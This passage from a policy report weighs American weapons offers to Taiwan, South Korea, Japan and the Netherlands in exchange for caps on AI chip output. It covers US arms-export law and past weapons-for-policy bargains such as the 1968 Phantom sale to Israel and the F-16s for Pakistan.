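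A restricted system may be worth more, relative to its price, than a weapon that is already for sale. A government can keep buying an available weapon until one more is barely worth the money, but it has never been able to buy the restricted one. If the submarines are worth between 20 percent more than they cost and twice what they cost, access to them is worth between $4 billion and $21 billion. Even the higher figure is less than the $34 billion in profit that South Korea's memory makers would lose in 2027 under a freeze. The first submarine is also about 12 years away, which reduces its present value by more than 40 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent a year.

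American officials would also worry about leaks. In 2024 South Korean police investigated whether former employees of the shipbuilder now called Hanwha Ocean had passed submarine designs to Taiwan. Hanwha is an obvious candidate to build the nuclear-powered submarines.

In 2015 Washington refused to share four technologies for South Korea's new fighter, the KF-21, including an advanced radar, and South Korean companies developed their own. But the fighter uses an American-designed engine, so South Korea needs American permission to export it. Promising quick approval would have little downside for the United States beyond some extra competition for its own manufacturers. If the promise led to an extra $1 billion of exports a year at a 15 percent margin, South Korean companies would earn an extra $150 million a year. This benefit could start within a year or two.

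### Making missiles in Japan

In joint production, Washington shares designs and the ally gets its own production line. Japan has done this for decades. It developed the SM-3 Block IIA interceptor with the United States, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries makes some of the interceptor's rocket motors. The company also builds Patriot interceptors under licence from Lockheed Martin.

Japan still depends on American factories to build Patriot interceptors. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Mitsubishi was making about 30 a year and could have doubled that, but Boeing could not supply enough seekers, the part that guides the interceptor to its target. Boeing did not expect its new capacity to start operating until 2027. The planned Japanese plant for AMRAAM air-to-air missiles could be delayed by similar shortages if it only assembles American parts. A licence to make seekers or rocket motors in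 Japan would be worth more to Tokyo than another assembly plant, though production would take years to start and Boeing or RTX would lose business.

An extra 30 interceptors a year would cost about $120 million to $150 million. On the assumptions used for the submarines, the right to make them is worth roughly $25 million to $150 million a year to Japan. Even at the top of that range, Mitsubishi would have to make an extra 200 to 250 interceptors a year to offset Tokyo Electron's loss in 2027. These figures exclude the value of a supply that China could not cut off by sinking cargo ships, which might matter more to Japan than the number of missiles.

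The United States wants this production too. In December 2023 Japan relaxed its export rules so that it could send weapons it makes under licence to the country that owns the design, and it has since supplied Patriot interceptors to the United States. Japan would therefore see little reason to limit its chip output in exchange for more production.

The United States has waited too long to offer Japan the F-22, a stealth fighter that Tokyo wanted in the 2000s. Congress banned its export in 1998, Lockheed finished building it in 2011, and Japan is now developing a new fighter with Britain and Italy.

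### The F-35 for Taiwan and the Netherlands

Taiwan has been interested in the F-35 stealth fighter for years. The United States offered the aircraft to the United Arab Emirates in 2020 but has never offered it to Taiwan, and it has not publicly explained why in detail.

The reason American officials and analysts mention most often is spying. Taiwan prosecuted 64 people for espionage for China in 2024, up from 10 in 2022, and most were serving or retired members of the armed forces. The increase may be partly because Taiwan is catching more spies. A pilot or mechanic who worked on the aircraft every day could tell Beijing a great deal about how to detect it, even though China already has some of its secrets. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to a conspiracy that stole data on the aircraft from American companies.

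The F-35 may also be of little use to Taiwan. China could destroy runways and parked aircraft with missiles at the start of a war, and the version that can take off from short strips still needs elaborate maintenance. South Korea's latest order, for up to 25 jets, had an estimated price of about $5 billion including support. At that rate, 40 would cost Taiwan about $8 billion, the same as its purchase of 66 F-16s. The right to buy them might be worth $1.6 billion to $8 billion if they survived long enough to fight. If paying for them meant buying fewer drones and mobile missiles, Taiwan could end up weaker. The sale would also anger Beijing years before the first jet arrived, which would probably be in 2032 or later.

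More targeting data would help Taiwan sooner. Taiwan needs to know where Chinese ships are to aim its coastal missiles and drones, and American satellites and aircraft can find them. Sharing more of this data could begin within months and would not use up scarce missiles, but the gain is impossible to estimate because governments don't publish how much they share. Taiwan's leaders also could not easily show voters what they had received in return for capping chip output, and Washington could stop sharing the data during a crisis.

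The Netherlands already flies the F-35, including in NATO's nuclear role, and it is hard to name a restricted American weapon it badly needs. Trump said in March 2025 that allies might one day get a version of the F-47, the next American fighter, that is about 10 percent less capable, but Dutch F-35s should last for decades.

The Dutch lack control over their F-35s because operators depend on the United States for software updates and for much of the data that helps the aircraft recognise threats. In 2025, European worries about this dependence led the Pentagon's F-35 office to deny publicly that the jet had a "kill switch". Israel may install its own systems. A similar right would be a real concession to the Netherlands, but every other F-35 buyer in Europe would then ask for it.

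Such an offer might still do little to persuade the Dutch government. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on the Netherlands and seven other European countries in a dispute over Greenland, then withdrew the threat. A Dutch government that wants to rely less on the United States would value more control over its aircraft, but in return it would have to give Washington a say over ASML, the country's most important company. Voters would also notice an ASML loss of €3 billion to €12 billion in 2027 much more easily than an improvement in software.

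### The possible offers

The money values in this table are what each offer might be worth to the ally, minus what the ally pays, with no discount for waiting. The dates assume that Washington makes the offer in 2027.

| Ally | System or access | Likely value | Main obstacle | Earliest useful date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | F-35 fighters | $1.6 billion to $8 billion, or less than nothing if they displace better weapons | Chinese spying and vulnerable runways | 2032 |
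| Taiwan | More targeting data | Impossible to price, possibly high | Leaks, and Washington's ability to cut it off | 2027 |
| South Korea | Guaranteed submarine fuel | $4 billion to $21 billion | Agreement that Congress would examine | Late 2030s |
| South Korea | Quick approval of exports containing American parts | About $150 million a year | Competition with American manufacturers | 2028 |
| Japan | Production of 30 more Patriot interceptors a year | $25 million to $150 million a year | Supply of seekers | 2028 |
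| Japan | Pillar 2 projects and a licensing exemption | $40 million a year or somewhat more | Secrecy rules, a new US law, and Australian and British consent | 2029 |
| Netherlands | More control over F-35 software and data | Mainly political | Other buyers would want it too | 2029 |

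## Who may legally promise weapons in exchange for chip policy

An American negotiator could make some of these offers on the president's authority alone, but others would need an act of Congress. The main law, the Arms Export Control Act, lets the president sell weapons abroad and gives Congress a short period to object. It does not appear to stop a president from selling weapons to Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands in return for a cap on chip output. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 may forbid attaching that condition to sales to Taiwan.

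### What the president can do alone

The president decides when to notify Congress of a sale, and the law sets no deadline. That allowed the White House to hold Taiwan's $14 billion package for most of a year after Congress had informally cleared it. The Pentagon manages the delivery queue and can change it without a vote. Even a signed letter of offer lets the United States cancel the sale if it decides the national interest requires it.

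According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), the administration must notify Congress at least 45 days before delivering a better weapon than the one in its original notification, and a large enough upgrade counts as a new sale.

Congress has given the executive unusual freedom to supply Taiwan from American weapons stocks. Under a 2024 law in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the defence secretary can transfer weapons until the end of 2029 with the secretary of state's agreement and 15 days' notice. The Pentagon can also resupply countries that give Taiwan their own weapons. The Foreign Assistance Act separately allows drawdowns for Taiwan of up to $1 billion a year. For most countries the emergency limit is $100 million a year, and a negotiation over chips would hardly count as an unforeseen emergency. In every case the Pentagon needs money from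 Congress to replace what it gives away.

Two executive orders guide officials on which buyers to favour. *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability* (White House, 2025), which Trump signed in April 2025, directs the State Department to list priority partners and the Pentagon to list weapons they might receive. The Pentagon must ensure that these transfers do not significantly harm the readiness of American forces, and early deliveries of Tomahawks or Patriots might do so. The February 2026 order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026), makes arms transfers a deliberate "tool of American foreign policy". It favours partners that have invested in their own defence, matter to American military plans or contribute to American economic security.

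A president could add a chip output cap to these criteria by signing another order. Under the present criteria, a cap might count against an ally, since the administration wants more chips. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that the 2026 order puts commercial aims above strategic ones. If so, the order suits an ally that pays full price better than one that expects a discount or a share of American weapons stockpiles. Both orders state that they create no enforceable rights, so an ally that capped output and then lost its priority could not sue under either. The next president could also revoke both orders on taking office.

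### How Congress can object

The 2026 order also moved the job of formally notifying Congress from the Pentagon to the State Department. The department first shows a large sale informally to the Senate and House foreign affairs committees, 20 to 40 days before the formal notification. If a member places a hold on the sale, the department usually waits, though it may go ahead. The formal notification then starts a waiting period that runs even when Congress is in recess. The period and the values that trigger it depend on the buyer:

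| | Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Major weapons | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other military goods and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction | $300 million | $200 million |
| Waiting period | 15 days | 30 days |

A sale that meets no objection clears both stages in about five to eight weeks for the three treaty allies and seven to ten weeks for Taiwan. The stalled Taiwan package has only the final 30-day stage left. The notification rules also cover loans from American stocks, so lending Taiwan even a few Mark 48 torpedoes would probably require a notification. Agreements to make American weapons abroad are subject to a similar requirement, whatever their value.

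These thresholds may rise. Shetty (2025), in *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 27 to 23 in July 2025 for a bill to raise them. Transparency International U.S. (2025), which criticises the bill, says it would raise the $25 million threshold to $105 million. The Congressional Research Service still listed the old figures in March 2026. The change would do little for a chip bargain, because it would save a few weeks on small sales, and most useful offers are large and take years to fill.

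Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, partly because the president can veto one. In 2019 the first Trump administration pushed through 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan by declaring an emergency, which removes the waiting period. Congress passed three resolutions against them, Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. Secretary of State Rubio used the same emergency power for sales to four Middle Eastern countries in March 2026. He could use it for Taiwan, but he would have to explain why a package the White House had held for months had become urgent.

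Congress has more influence than this record suggests. In 1986 President Reagan agreed to drop Stinger missiles from a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, and the Senate still came within one vote of overriding his veto of a resolution against the sale. Congress can also pass an ordinary law to stop or change a sale at any time before delivery. The Democrats who take control in January 2027 would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto, but they could attach a restriction to a spending bill the president wanted to sign.

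The president depends on Congress most for money. In 2016, after members objected to subsidising F-16s for Pakistan, the State Department told Pakistan to pay for them itself, and the offer expired. Congress could likewise refuse to fund a $2 billion discount on Taiwan's missiles. *US House approves Taiwan defense bill* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that a House committee has approved up to $1 billion for Taiwan's defence in 2027, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Congress would also have to write any new licensing exemption, as it did for AUKUS.

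### Whether the Taiwan Relations Act forbids a chip condition

Section 3(a) of the Taiwan Relations Act commits the United States to make available the weapons Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". Under section 3(b), the president and Congress must decide the nature and quantity of those weapons "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". The word "solely" seems to rule out making the weapons conditional on chip policy. Suppose American officers conclude that Taiwan needs 400 more missiles, but the president will sell them only if Taiwan caps its chip output. The number Taiwan receives would then depend on chip policy as well as on its needs.

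Defenders of presidential discretion can answer that section 3(b) covers the nature and quantity of weapons but not their timing. The German Marshall Fund counts earlier pauses in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015, and says the reason was often concern about cooperation with Beijing. *Six Assurances and Trump's Arms Sale Policy toward Taiwan* (Guo, 2026) quotes Steve Yates of the Heritage Foundation, who considers it common to delay an announcement until after a diplomatic priority. A Hoover Institution essay defends the current delay in similar terms.

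These precedents support postponing a sale better than they support attaching a condition to it. Taiwan eventually gets the weapons after a postponement, but it might never get them if it refused a cap on chip output. None of the earlier pauses is known to have depended on Taiwan changing its economic policy.

Still, Taiwan would struggle to enforce the word "solely". Chappell's *Why Courts Don't Enforce Arms Transfer Restrictions Under U.S. Law* (2024) finds that judges usually dismiss suits over arms transfers without deciding whether the government broke the law. Plaintiffs often cannot show that the transfer caused their injury or that a ruling would repair it. Judges also treat such decisions as political questions, and some of the laws give private parties no right to sue.

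Most of Chappell's cases were attempts to stop weapons or aid, whereas Taiwan would want to obtain weapons, and a court order releasing them would repair its injury more directly. But a judge would have to decide how many missiles Taiwan needs, and courts would almost certainly leave that decision to the president and Congress. Taiwan's government would also be reluctant to sue its main protector. *Taiwan and the Foreign Affairs Constitution* also raises the question of whether section 3 intrudes on the president's power over foreign policy. That objection seems weak for arms sales, since the president makes them under laws Congress passed.

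The safest offer legally is one that adds to what Taiwan is already due. The United States still meets its obligation under the Taiwan Relations Act if it provides every weapon it thinks Taiwan needs and offers something extra in exchange for a cap on chip output. But Taiwan would give up little for a weapon it doesn't need, and the United States should already be providing any weapon Taiwan badly needs. Offering earlier delivery largely avoids this problem, because officials have already settled which weapons Taiwan will get and how many.

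A cap on chip output might create a legal reason for extra weapons. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China 201 Taiwan Policy Framework* (2026) quotes John Holdridge, then an assistant secretary of state, arguing in 1982 that China's peaceful policy "bore directly on the defense needs of Taiwan". By the same reasoning, if a cap weakened the silicon shield and made an attack more likely, Taiwan would need more weapons, and the president could supply them on that ground alone. The argument would not justify withholding weapons from Taiwan for refusing a cap.

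### The Six Assurances

In August 1982 the United States told China in a joint communiqué that it intended to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan. A month earlier, Reagan had sent Taiwan's president six assurances: Washington had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, consult Beijing about them, mediate between the two sides, revise the Taiwan Relations Act or take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan, and it would never press Taiwan to negotiate with China.

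None of the assurances forbids a condition about chips, and none is law. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) counts 11 laws since 2017 that refer to them, but does not settle whether the assurances bind future policy. The three official texts use different verb tenses, but none contains a US promise never to consult Beijing about arms sales. Guo reports that Richard Bush, a former chair of the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, thinks this technically allows consultation. Rush Doshi replies that after 40 years of bipartisan practice, "has not" now means "will not".

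The Trump administration has taken both positions. In February 2026 Trump said of Xi and the arms sales, "I'm talking to him about it." Martina and Brunnstrom (2026) report in *Senior US diplomat says Taiwan arms sale does not hinge on China* that Michael DeSombre, a senior diplomat, told Congress in June that the stalled package did not depend on talks with Beijing and that the assurances still guided policy.

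Under the MIRI draft, Washington could hardly avoid consulting Beijing if China made its consent to a cap depend on arms sales to Taiwan.

A bill now in Congress, the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act, would let Congress review any decision to pause or end arms sales to Taiwan or to negotiate with China about them. It would restrain a president who threatened to withhold weapons, but not one who offered more. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

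### Long-range missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an understanding among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands belong to it, while Taiwan and China do not. Its strictest rules cover Category I, which includes missiles and drones able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km. By default, members refuse to export these, with rare exceptions for buyers that give binding assurances about their use. They have also agreed not to export factories for making them.

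The Tomahawk probably falls under Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which covers missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Its warhead weighs only about 450 kg, but it flies 1,600 km, and the rules count the heavier payload it could carry over a shorter distance. The United States has still agreed to sell Tomahawks to Japan, Australia and the Netherlands. It is free to do so because the regime is not a treaty and other members have no veto. A Tomahawk factory in Japan would be a clearer breach. Taiwan's orders raise less difficulty because the longest-range missiles it is buying for its HIMARS launchers carry well under 500 kg and fly only about 300 km.

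Trump's April 2025 order directed officials to reconsider the Missile Technology Control Regime's Category I restrictions and consider supplying such weapons to "certain partners", as WorldECR's *Trump orders overhaul of weapons export controls to fast-track foreign sales* (2025) reports. A president can thus relax American policy without Congress, though he must still notify it of a large sale. But other members of the regime, including Russia, could cite the exception when they wanted to sell their own long-range missiles.

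### Approvals for each kind of offer

The times below cover approval only, not production or delivery.

| Offer | Who must approve it | Time for approval | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier place in the delivery queue | Pentagon or president | Days to weeks | Pentagon or president, at any time |
| Large new sale to Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands | President, unless Congress passes a law against it | 5 to 8 weeks | President, or Congress by law, until delivery |
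| Large new sale to Taiwan | The same, based on Taiwan's needs | 7 to 10 weeks, or 30 days for the stalled package | The same |
| Weapons for Taiwan from American stocks | Defence secretary and secretary of state, or president | About 15 days | President, or Congress by law, until delivery |
| Loan of weapons | As for a sale of the same value | As for a sale | Pentagon, by recalling them |
| Category I missiles | As for a sale, plus an exception to missile export policy | As for a sale, plus time to agree assurances | As for a sale |
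| Discount or grant | Congress, by providing money | Months, often a full budget cycle | Congress, until the money is spent |
| New licensing exemption | Congress, then the State Department | A year or more | Congress by law |
| Submarine fuel for South Korea | President, after Congress reviews a nuclear agreement | Over a year of talks, then 60 days of congressional session | A later president, or Congress by law, until delivery |

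## What past weapons-for-policy bargains achieved

American presidents have the legal power to make most of these offers, and they have tried many times to trade weapons for policy changes. In the best-known count, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and more than a third of the successes were simple exchanges, such as weapons for the use of a military base. None of the bargains described here traded weapons for a limit on an ally's largest industry, so each is only a partial guide to what a cap on chip output would require.

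### How often arms have bought influence

In *Arms as Influence*, Sislin (1994) collected 191 cases between 1950 and 1992 in which the United States used arms transfers to try to change a recipient's behavior. He classed each attempt as a success or a failure, depending on whether the recipient complied, then tested 16 factors that might explain the results.

Sislin coded 80 of the attempts, or 42 percent, as successes, according to the Cato Institute's *Risky Business*, which argues for selling fewer weapons and calls even this rate too generous. In 30 of the successes, the United States traded weapons for access to bases (20 cases), raw materials (five), or orders for more American weapons (five). Excluding these 30 cases lowers the rate to 31 percent.

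That adjustment probably goes too far. It drops the successful purchases but keeps any failed attempts to buy the same things, which makes the rest of the record look worse. It also drops the cases closest in form to a deal for a cap, because Washington would be buying the cap openly too. But a host gives up far less by accepting a base than it would by accepting a cap, and it often wants the American troops who come with the base.

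The Cato Institute also points out that Sislin looked only at immediate results. If an ally accepted a cap in 2027 and abandoned it in 2028, the bargain might still count as a success under his method.

Sislin found five conditions that made success more likely. An offer of weapons for a cap would meet some of them:

| Condition that raised the success rate | Would an offer of weapons for a cap meet it? |
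|---|---|
| Washington used promises or rewards | Yes, if the ally sees the weapons as something new |
| The request concerned foreign policy | Mostly no, because a cap restricts companies at home |
| The recipient had a civilian government | Yes, in all four cases |
| Washington supplied more of the recipient's arms | Yes for imports, though South Korea and Japan make many of their own weapons |
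| The attempt came in the first half of the Cold War | No, and American power was greater then |

Later research on military aid is more discouraging. Tessman and Sullivan's *Bang for the Buck?* found that countries' cooperation with the United States between 1990 and 2004 fell significantly as American military aid rose. A later version, *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, controls for how similar the recipient's preferences already were to those of the United States. One explanation is that Washington gives most to governments whose help it badly needs, and those governments are freer to refuse its requests. Countries that cooperated also tended to receive less aid afterwards, so an ally might worry about receiving less once it had capped its chip output.

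The finding may have little bearing on the chip-producing allies, which mostly pay for their weapons. It also doesn't prove that aid fails. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) argues that aid can work as insurance, with the donor helping steady the recipient's income. If the donor gives more in bad years, high aid will coincide with low cooperation even when both sides keep their bargain.

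Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, thinks aid influences recipients best when it has conditions. He thinks American officials avoid conditions because they fear the recipient will turn to China, Russia or Iran. None of the chip-producing allies would turn to those countries, but the Netherlands can buy European weapons, and Japan and South Korea can build more of their own. Sadykova (2016), in the master's thesis *Do Arms Have Influence?*, cites research that found a supplier loses all its leverage once the recipient has an alternative. Her own analysis found more cooperation after transfers of aircraft, but not after transfers of every type of weapon.

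Smaller allies can also use arms sales to put pressure on Washington. *Arms for influence?* (Spindel 2023) describes how Taiwan did this in the 1970s, when the United States was opening relations with China and wanted to wind down its arms supplies to the island. Taiwanese leaders reminded Washington of their loyalty and warned that other allies were watching. In December 1972 the United States agreed to let Taiwan build F-5E fighters, which Taiwan had been requesting for a year and a half. American arms sales to the island rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, after Washington broke off formal relations.

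Pakistan tried similar appeals, but Spindel argues they failed because its overtures to China made its claims of loyalty hard to believe. All four chip-producing allies could make such claims convincingly. If a president made Taiwan's $14 billion package depend on a cap on chip output, Taipei could tell Tokyo and Seoul that they might be next, and Washington might release the weapons without getting the cap.

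### Why the success rate is a poor forecast

Presidents tend to offer weapons for a policy change when they think the other government might agree, and rarely when a refusal looks certain. The recorded attempts therefore probably include too many easy requests and too few as demanding as a chip output cap.

As an invented example, suppose that 30 of every 50 attempts are modest requests, which succeed 60 percent of the time, and the other 20 are difficult ones, which succeed 15 percent of the time. The overall success rate would be 42 percent, the same as Sislin's, but a negotiator with a difficult request would have a 15 percent chance. The real gap could be larger or smaller.

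Some successes may also be missing from the record. Research on economic sanctions has found that governments willing to give in often do so before anyone imposes sanctions. The influence of arms sales can be even harder to observe. Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, distinguishes direct bargaining from structural power, in which the supplier shapes the choices open to the recipient. A Japanese government that depends on American missiles may drop a policy because it expects Washington to object, leaving no offer or threat for researchers to record.

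It is also hard to tell whether the weapons caused the change. Some governments would have done what Washington wanted anyway, and a count of compliant governments includes them. Individual cases help because they show what each side wanted before the offer and what it did afterwards.

### Phantom jets for Israel, 1968

In 1968 Israel wanted to buy 50 F-4 Phantoms, among the best American fighters. France, its main supplier, had stopped selling it combat aircraft the year before, so Israel had few alternatives. American officials wanted Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, also proposed that Israel get American consent before acquiring nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, and let Americans inspect certain sites twice a year.

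Before the talks began, Israeli Prime Minister Levi Eshkol sent word that he expected them to start without any link to the treaty, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (1968). When Warnke presented written terms on 5 November, Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin replied, "We were told more than once that there would be no conditions." Rabin asked whether the official position was that Israel would get no Phantoms without conditions. Warnke answered, "That would be my recommendation," according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

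After a third meeting on 8 November, Israeli representatives appealed to the White House, which had the Pentagon drop the proposed memorandum, according to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*. Israel got the aircraft by repeating an existing pledge not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and by promising not to carry such weapons on American planes. The two governments kept different definitions of "introduce". Rabin thought only a tested weapon counted, while Warnke thought possession was enough.

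Washington kept some leverage until it delivered the jets. Warnke's final letter, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, states that a breach of the pledge would count as "unusual and compelling circumstances", the standard ground for cancelling an American arms sale. In 1969 senior Pentagon officials wanted to use the deliveries to press Israel again. President Nixon refused, which left the United States "with no leverage whatsoever", according to Burr and Cohen's *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is...* (2014). Israel has never signed the treaty.

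Warnke set out his conditions after Israel had come to expect the aircraft, so the conditions looked like a threat to withhold the planes. He was also asking for something Israel probably could no longer give. Nobody had told him that the CIA had concluded Israel already had a nuclear weapons capability.

A cap on chip output should be easier to negotiate in some ways, because fabs are hard to hide and lost chip sales can be measured in money, whereas Israel saw the bomb as protection against destruction. But a negotiator would have little leverage, as Warnke did, if the president wanted to sell the weapons anyway. The White House counts South Korea's planned weapons purchases as a gain for the United States, so South Korean officials could reasonably doubt that it would refuse the sales over memory chips.

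### Faster arms sales to the Gulf states, 2015

In 2015 President Obama wanted the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council to accept an agreement that would limit Iran's nuclear programme and lift sanctions. The monarchies were not parties to the talks, but their open opposition would have helped the deal's critics in Congress.

At Camp David in May 2015, Obama promised the Gulf governments closer security cooperation, "especially on fast-tracking arms transfers", according to the White House's *U.S.-Gulf Cooperation Council Camp David Joint Statement* (2015). The statement also endorsed a comprehensive and verifiable deal with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Obama Bolsters Gulf Allies Wary of Iran* describes this endorsement as something the Gulf governments gave in return.

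Negotiators completed the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015. On 3 August, Secretary of State John Kerry met the Gulf foreign ministers in Qatar and agreed to speed up arms sales that had "taken too long in the past", according to DW's *Kerry reassures GCC states over Iran nuclear deal* (2015). MEED's *GCC backs nuclear deal* (2015) reports that the ministers agreed the deal would contribute to the region's long-term security once fully implemented. Qatar's minister was less enthusiastic, calling the deal "the best option among other options", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US to speed up arms sales to Gulf after Iran deal* (2015).

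Obama got the Gulf states' public support for the Iran nuclear deal, but it is hard to know how much the weapons contributed, because those states could not stop the deal and had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, a think tank, judged that the Camp David commitments would not transform the relationship, partly because the statement was so vague about how to counter Iran. Qatar was waiting to buy F-15 fighters and Kuwait to buy F/A-18s, but the administration did not formally notify Congress of those sales until November 2016, 15 months after Kerry's pledge.

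The support did not last either, as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates welcomed President Trump's 2018 decision to leave the Iran deal. They gave up little by making a public statement and could easily abandon it, whereas an ally that accepted a cap on chip output would lose sales every quarter.

The Gulf governments feared that the Iran deal would leave them less safe, and Washington offered weapons to make up for it. Similarly, if Taiwan believed that a cap on chip output weakened its silicon shield, weapons would address that fear directly, but they would do much less for TSMC's shareholders.

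### F-35s for the United Arab Emirates, 2020

The United Arab Emirates had long wanted the F-35, but the United States had refused to sell it, partly because American law protects Israel's military advantage over its neighbours. In August 2020 the UAE agreed to establish relations with Israel, and Israel agreed to suspend its plan to annex parts of the West Bank. Israel's prime minister denied that the fighters were part of the deal. An Emirati minister, Anwar Gargash, said the agreement should remove any obstacle to the sale.

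In November 2020 the Trump administration notified Congress of a $23.4 billion package for the UAE that included up to 50 F-35s, along with drones and munitions. The Senate narrowly failed to block it. The UAE signed an agreement to buy the aircraft on 20 January 2021, Trump's last day in office.

The Biden administration paused the sale for a review, then said in April that it would proceed. But the two governments disagreed over how the UAE might use the aircraft and how it would keep their secrets from China. American officials were particularly worried about equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in the UAE's phone network. In December 2021, just after ordering 80 Rafale fighters from France, the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, limits on its operations and the cost.

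The UAE kept its relations with Israel even though it did not get the jets. This suggests that the F-35 was a bonus and that the UAE had other reasons to agree, including trade and a shared fear of Iran. By Sislin's method, the bargain would probably count as a success for Washington, since the UAE did what the United States wanted. An ally considering a cap would see that the UAE made its concession first and then had to negotiate again with a new president. South Korea has had a similar experience with its submarines, which were approved long before any agreement on fuel.

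A chip-producing ally would have a better way to respond if the weapons failed to arrive, because it could let its factories produce more. That threat would give Washington a reason to keep its promise. It would weaken after a few years, though, because TSMC could not quickly build the fabs it had canceled because of the cap.

### F-16s for Pakistan in the 1980s

The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1979 because Pakistan was building a plant to enrich uranium. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington now needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in military and economic aid over six years and agreed to sell it 40 F-16s, the first of which arrived in 1983.

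Pakistan helped in Afghanistan, which was Washington's most urgent request. The United States also wanted Pakistan not to build a nuclear weapon, and American officials argued that better conventional weapons would make it feel less need for one. Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, gave assurances about the nuclear programme but continued it.

In 1985, Congress tried to make the condition firmer with the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certificates through 1989, despite growing evidence about the programme. Bush refused in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The United States then withheld 28 more F-16s, some of which Pakistan had already paid for, and stored them in Arizona. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

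Pakistan knew how much the United States needed it against the Soviet Union, and this severely limited American influence, according to research by T. V. Paul that Sadykova reviews. Washington could face the same problem with an output cap. If Japan exceeded its limit on chipmaking tools during a crisis with China, an American president would hardly withhold missiles from Japan. This might reassure Japan, but would also give it less reason to respect the limit.

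Nuclear weapons are harder to bargain over than chips. By the time President George H. W. Bush withheld F-16s from Pakistan in 1990, the country could already build a nuclear weapon. If inspectors found a fab producing too many AI chips, they could act before it made most of the excess, and the fab could compensate by producing less the next quarter.

The United States did better with two of the chip-producing allies. South Korea canceled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, and Taiwan stopped similar work soon afterwards and closed a suspicious reactor in 1988. Both depended on American protection, and Miller cites Victor Cha's *Powerplay* for the argument that such dependence gave Washington great leverage in East Asia during the Cold War. But American officials won these concessions largely by threatening to withdraw support. The same threats might win a cap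 on chip output, but they would damage the alliances much more than an offer of extra weapons would.

### Japan's memory-chip cuts and the FS-X fighter

Japan has limited its chip output under American pressure before. In the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, and American competitors accused them of selling below cost. In the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986, Tokyo promised to prevent such sales in the United States and other countries. A side letter recorded an expectation that foreign companies would win 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years.

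In early 1987, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, told chipmakers to produce fewer memory chips so that prices would rise. It first asked for a cut of about a tenth, then for deeper cuts. This "administrative guidance" had no legal force, but companies usually followed it.

The United States obtained the agreement with trade pressure. It suspended cases that could have put heavy duties on Japanese chips. In April 1987 it imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics because it judged that Japan was not complying. It lifted some of the tariffs later that year.

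The cuts were less painful than they looked because demand recovered and memory prices rose steeply. Japanese chipmakers earned large profits on what they sold, mostly at the expense of computer makers and their customers. This suggests that scarcity could make up for much of what a cap cost chipmakers. The high prices also helped Samsung, which the agreement did not cover, to expand. A future cap that left out a capable producer would probably help that producer expand too.

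The European Community also complained that the arrangement made chips more expensive in Europe. In 1988 a panel under the GATT, the trade rules of the time, found that Japan's controls on cheap exports illegally restricted trade. Governments that capped AI chips could expect similar complaints, although they would probably invoke the national security exception.

The 1987 cuts were a much smaller sacrifice than a cap on AI chips would be. They lasted months and came during a glut, when producers already had reason to cut output. A cap would restrict a growing business for years, while customers want more chips than the factories can make.

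During the chip dispute, Japan was also planning to develop its own fighter, the FS-X, and the Pentagon pressed it to use an American design. Tokyo agreed in 1987 to base the aircraft on the F-16 and signed a development agreement with Washington in November 1988. Members of Congress and Commerce Department officials complained that the deal would give Japan valuable aerospace technology, so the new Bush administration reopened the terms in 1989. It secured about 40 percent of the production work for American companies and withheld some of the flight-control software. The aircraft entered service in 2000 as the F-2.

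No American official is known to have offered Japan fighter technology in exchange for lower chip output. MITI ordered its cuts more than a year before the fighter agreement, and tariffs were the obvious pressure behind them. But the two disputes affected each other politically. Clyde Prestowitz, a former Commerce Department official who had worked on the semiconductor negotiations, became a leading critic of the FS-X because he feared that Japan would do to American aircraft makers what it had done to American chipmakers. American negotiators wanted access to the fighter's new radar, which relied on Japanese semiconductor technology.

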